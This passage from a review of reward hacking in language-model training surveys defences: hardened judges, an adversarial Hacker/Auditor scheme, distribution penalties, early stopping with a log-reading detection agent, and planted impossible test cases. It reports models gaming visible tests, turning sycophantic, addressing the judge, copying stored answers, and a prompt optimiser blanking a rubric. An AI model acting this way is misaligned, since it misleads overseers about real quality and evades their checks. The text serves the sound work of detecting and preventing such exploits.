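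Simpler measures were less reliable. One was to remove the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty answers from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning. When the smaller Qwen2.5-7B reasoned first and voted five times, its acceptance rate on arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning before scoring did help Wahi's judge, so developers should measure its effect on each judge.

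The hardened judge rejects one family of exploits, answers that start and then stop. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases from the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also mislead a judge. In those comparisons, they tested fixed phrases instead of letting a policy search for new ones. That matters because in Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking one pattern sometimes let another take over. A dialogue judge would need different examples, such as transcripts in which a user thanks the assistant for a refund it never made.

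### Training an opponent to find the exploits

Collecting examples by hand works only for exploits somebody has already thought of. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the Hacker, to find new exploits and another, the Auditor, to recognise them. The Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A$ that a high-scoring response is genuine. The Hacker also gets more reward for responses that get past the Auditor, so each has to adapt to the other.

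The developer then freezes the Auditor and trains the real policy with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the gate stricter. On average, the Auditor gave genuine responses a probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21, although the reward model scored them almost equally. With $\gamma=2$, a response at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one at 0.21 keeps 4%.

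These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Gaming means passing visible tests by cheating, and sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Gaming | Code solved on hidden tests | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| Ordinary reward with KL penalty | 43.7% | 34.8% | 53.8% | 70.1 |
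| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The Auditor preserved nearly all the benefit of training and removed most of the sycophancy that training had added, but gaming remained almost five times as common as before training. Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor outperformed retraining because it checks every response throughout training, whereas a policy can learn to get around a reward model that is repaired only once.

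The fault remains in the reward model, so the result depends on how much of it the Auditor detects. In a related experiment, an Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on gaming cut it to 19.6%. An Auditor evidently misses exploits much more often when it was not trained on that kind.

Using the method in a simulated conversation would raise two further difficulties. It needs the reward model's activations, which a developer who rents a judge from another company does not have. Multiplying by $A^\gamma$ also works only if rewards are positive. In PPDPP, a failed conversation can earn −1, and multiplying would shrink that penalty for a suspicious conversation, which raises its reward. The developer would first have to shift the scale so that all rewards are positive.

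None of these judge repairs corrects a simulated user who gives in to threats.

### Correcting the reward formula

Some faults lie in the reward formula rather than in the simulator or the judge. PPDPP's turn penalty gave a hurried two-turn conversation a reward of 0.7 and a fuller six-turn conversation 0.5. Without the penalty, the hurried conversation gets 0.8 and the fuller one 1.0. The developer can calculate the effect of such a change on rewards before training. However, a planner trained without a penalty may drag conversations out.

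Adding what a formula omits is harder. A negotiator's reward could subtract points for false statements, but a judge would have to recognise them, and it can be wrong too. If the developer can state the rule exactly, a program should enforce it. For example, a program can check an announced refund against the account records, and the policy can't change the result by rewording its message.

### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

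If the developer cannot find or repair every fault, they can limit how far training moves the policy. The usual way is to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the KL term, which compares the probabilities of actions, with one that compares what the policies actually end up doing. Let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of steps on which policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$. Their objective is

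$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\text{base}}}\right)^{2}\right]-1$$

They include this term because they define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under the base policy.

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. With correlation $r$, the true reward is then $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy.
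2. Training raises the proxy but may lower the remainder. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can fall by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.
3. The true gain is therefore at least $r\times(\text{proxy gain})-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

The invented negotiation, in which 1% of the starting moves are threats, shows how the two penalties differ. Replacing every repeated offer with a trade, as the designer wants, gives a KL divergence of 0.70 and a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 1.0. Making threats on half of all moves gives 1.6 and 4.9. The harmful change is therefore penalized 2.3 times as much as the good one under KL and 4.9 times as much under $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, because squaring the ratio heavily penalizes turning a rare action into a common one. At its best setting, the KL penalty raises the true value from 0.44 to 0.48, and the planner still repeats its offer on 24% of moves. The $\chi^2$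 penalty at its best setting raises the true value to 0.56 and eliminates repeated offers. Threats make up about 4% of moves in both cases.

The penalty should also compare the situations that the trained and base policies reach, not only their actions. In the traffic simulation, a car that brakes slightly more on a ramp changes its actions only a little, but it causes a traffic jam that would seldom occur under the base policy. Small changes in several replies can likewise add up to a conversation that the base policy would almost never have produced. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their penalty prevented reward hacking better than the KL penalty on actions did, including in their experiment with a language model.

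The guaranteed lower limit in step 3 can be positive only if $r$ is greater than $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or above about 0.71, because the proxy gain in the same units can never exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The negotiation's correlation is 0.66, so the theoretical value of $\lambda$ would leave that planner where it started. Developers also rarely know $r$, because measuring it requires true scores, so they have to tune $\lambda$ against an outside test.

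Both penalties leave the fault in place and discourage the policy from exploiting it, but they also discourage useful new behaviour. This is a poor trade-off when the starting policy is bad, as RLVER's was.

### Stopping before the exploit spreads

Stopping early also leaves the fault in place, and it works only if the developer knows when the exploit begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how much that moment varies. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or answer health questions, with a language model scoring each response against written criteria. They added 0.5 to that score whenever a second judge found a planted feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format.

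Because the researchers knew the size of the bonus, they could track the two parts of the reward separately. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where the gap between the total and the original score was large and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. The original score is also a language model's judgment, but separate benchmarks confirmed the damage. On an instruction-following test, all three hacked models trained for that task scored between 23.7% and 27.3%, below the untrained model's 31.7%. A model trained without the bonus scored 33.3%.

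The researchers also built a detection agent, a language model that reads the training logs without access to the planted bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears, and narrows down the step at which it began to rise sharply. The researchers compared this agent with a fixed monitor that reads each step in isolation.

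| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Detection agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Health, blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 | 169 |

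An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones during the first 60 steps. Features with higher ratios tended to surge sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with real quality. A developer who suspects a particular habit can calculate this ratio early, but six runs are too few to predict from it when the habit will surge.

A fixed number of steps would not work as a stopping rule. Stopping at step 60 would have avoided all six exploits but given up most of the training in the slower cases. Beigi and colleagues saw similar variation in timing. Code gaming broke out early and abruptly, while sycophancy emerged only after reward and performance had risen together for a long period. Exploits also spread quickly once they start. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Developers therefore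 need saved versions of the policy, since they will often notice the problem only after it has spread.

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average. It looks back over a log, so it is better suited to choosing which saved version to restore than to raising an immediate alarm. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so it could not measure false alarms. Each run also had only one planted feature. The agent finds the exploit but does not repair the judge, so the same reward would probably produce the same exploit in the next run.

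### Monitoring for exploits

Training can use a monitor's findings to discourage an exploit, but the policy may then learn to avoid the monitor. In the OdysSim project, between 20% and 25% of outputs contained statements directed at the judge instead of at the other speaker. A detector cut these to near zero. This is worth doing because such statements are useless to a real user, but it does not establish that the policy stopped appealing to the judge. A policy can also please a judge through tone, length or flattery, without making any statement the detector would catch. The vetoes in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment failed in this way. To find out whether a policy has stopped appealing to the judge, a developer would have to score the outputs with a new judge or with people and see whether quality rose as the statements disappeared.

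A monitor can also use impossible cases to detect an exploit without recognising it. In Wahi's set of 47 contract-review cases, one had a faulty answer key that no honest analysis could match. Agents that scored 100% had found a stored copy of the answers. Without access to those files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. A dialogue developer could do the same with a simulated donor who has no money, or a customer who asks for something that company rules forbid. If the policy starts to succeed with them, the simulator or the judge is at fault. These cases would not expose a policy that flatters only the users it can win over.

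Biddulph and Carroll propose making the exploit readable by optimising the model's prompt. Reinforcement learning encodes an exploit in the model's weights, whereas prompt optimisation expresses it as written instructions. An instruction to agree with users who trust AI uncritically, or to leave out objections, is easy to recognise as a fault. A developer could therefore optimise a prompt against the proxy reward, read the result, and repair the reward before training any weights.

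Wahi's experience with an early prototype supports this but also shows a risk. An optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the judge's output after that, and silently entered a 3 for every rating. Since a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the empty rubric. The automatic selection missed the problem, but anyone reading the prompt could see it, and a human audit caught it.

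A suspicious optimised prompt is stronger evidence of a fault than a clean one is of no fault. An exploit such as "agree with anxious users" is easier to write as an instruction than a slight shift in tone that happens to please one simulator, and weight training may find exploits that no prompt optimiser tried. Prompt optimisation is best used as a low-compute search for faults before training, followed by tests on held-out simulators and people.

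### A first repair for each fault

| Fault | First repair | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user reacts unlike real users | Fine-tune it on real users' messages, including reactions to the tactic in question | Moderate: people preferred the resulting assistant in Suh and colleagues' trial, which covered only writing |
| Fine-tuned simulator is repetitive or easy to recognise | Adversarial rounds with a new classifier each time | Limited: Zhu and colleagues improved the prediction of chatbot failures but trained no policy |
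| Judge accepts a known empty pattern | Add examples of the pattern, labelled as wrong | Strong for similar patterns, weak for others |
| Judge has exploits that nobody has listed | Train an opponent to find them and reduce their reward | Moderate: large reductions in three tasks, none of them a simulated conversation |
| Reward formula favours the wrong outcome | Change the formula, and use a coded check where the rule is exact | Clear from arithmetic, but untested with users |
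| Fault is unknown or too costly to repair | Save versions, test them on held-out simulators, and penalise distance from the starting policy | Moderate for limiting the damage; the fault remains |
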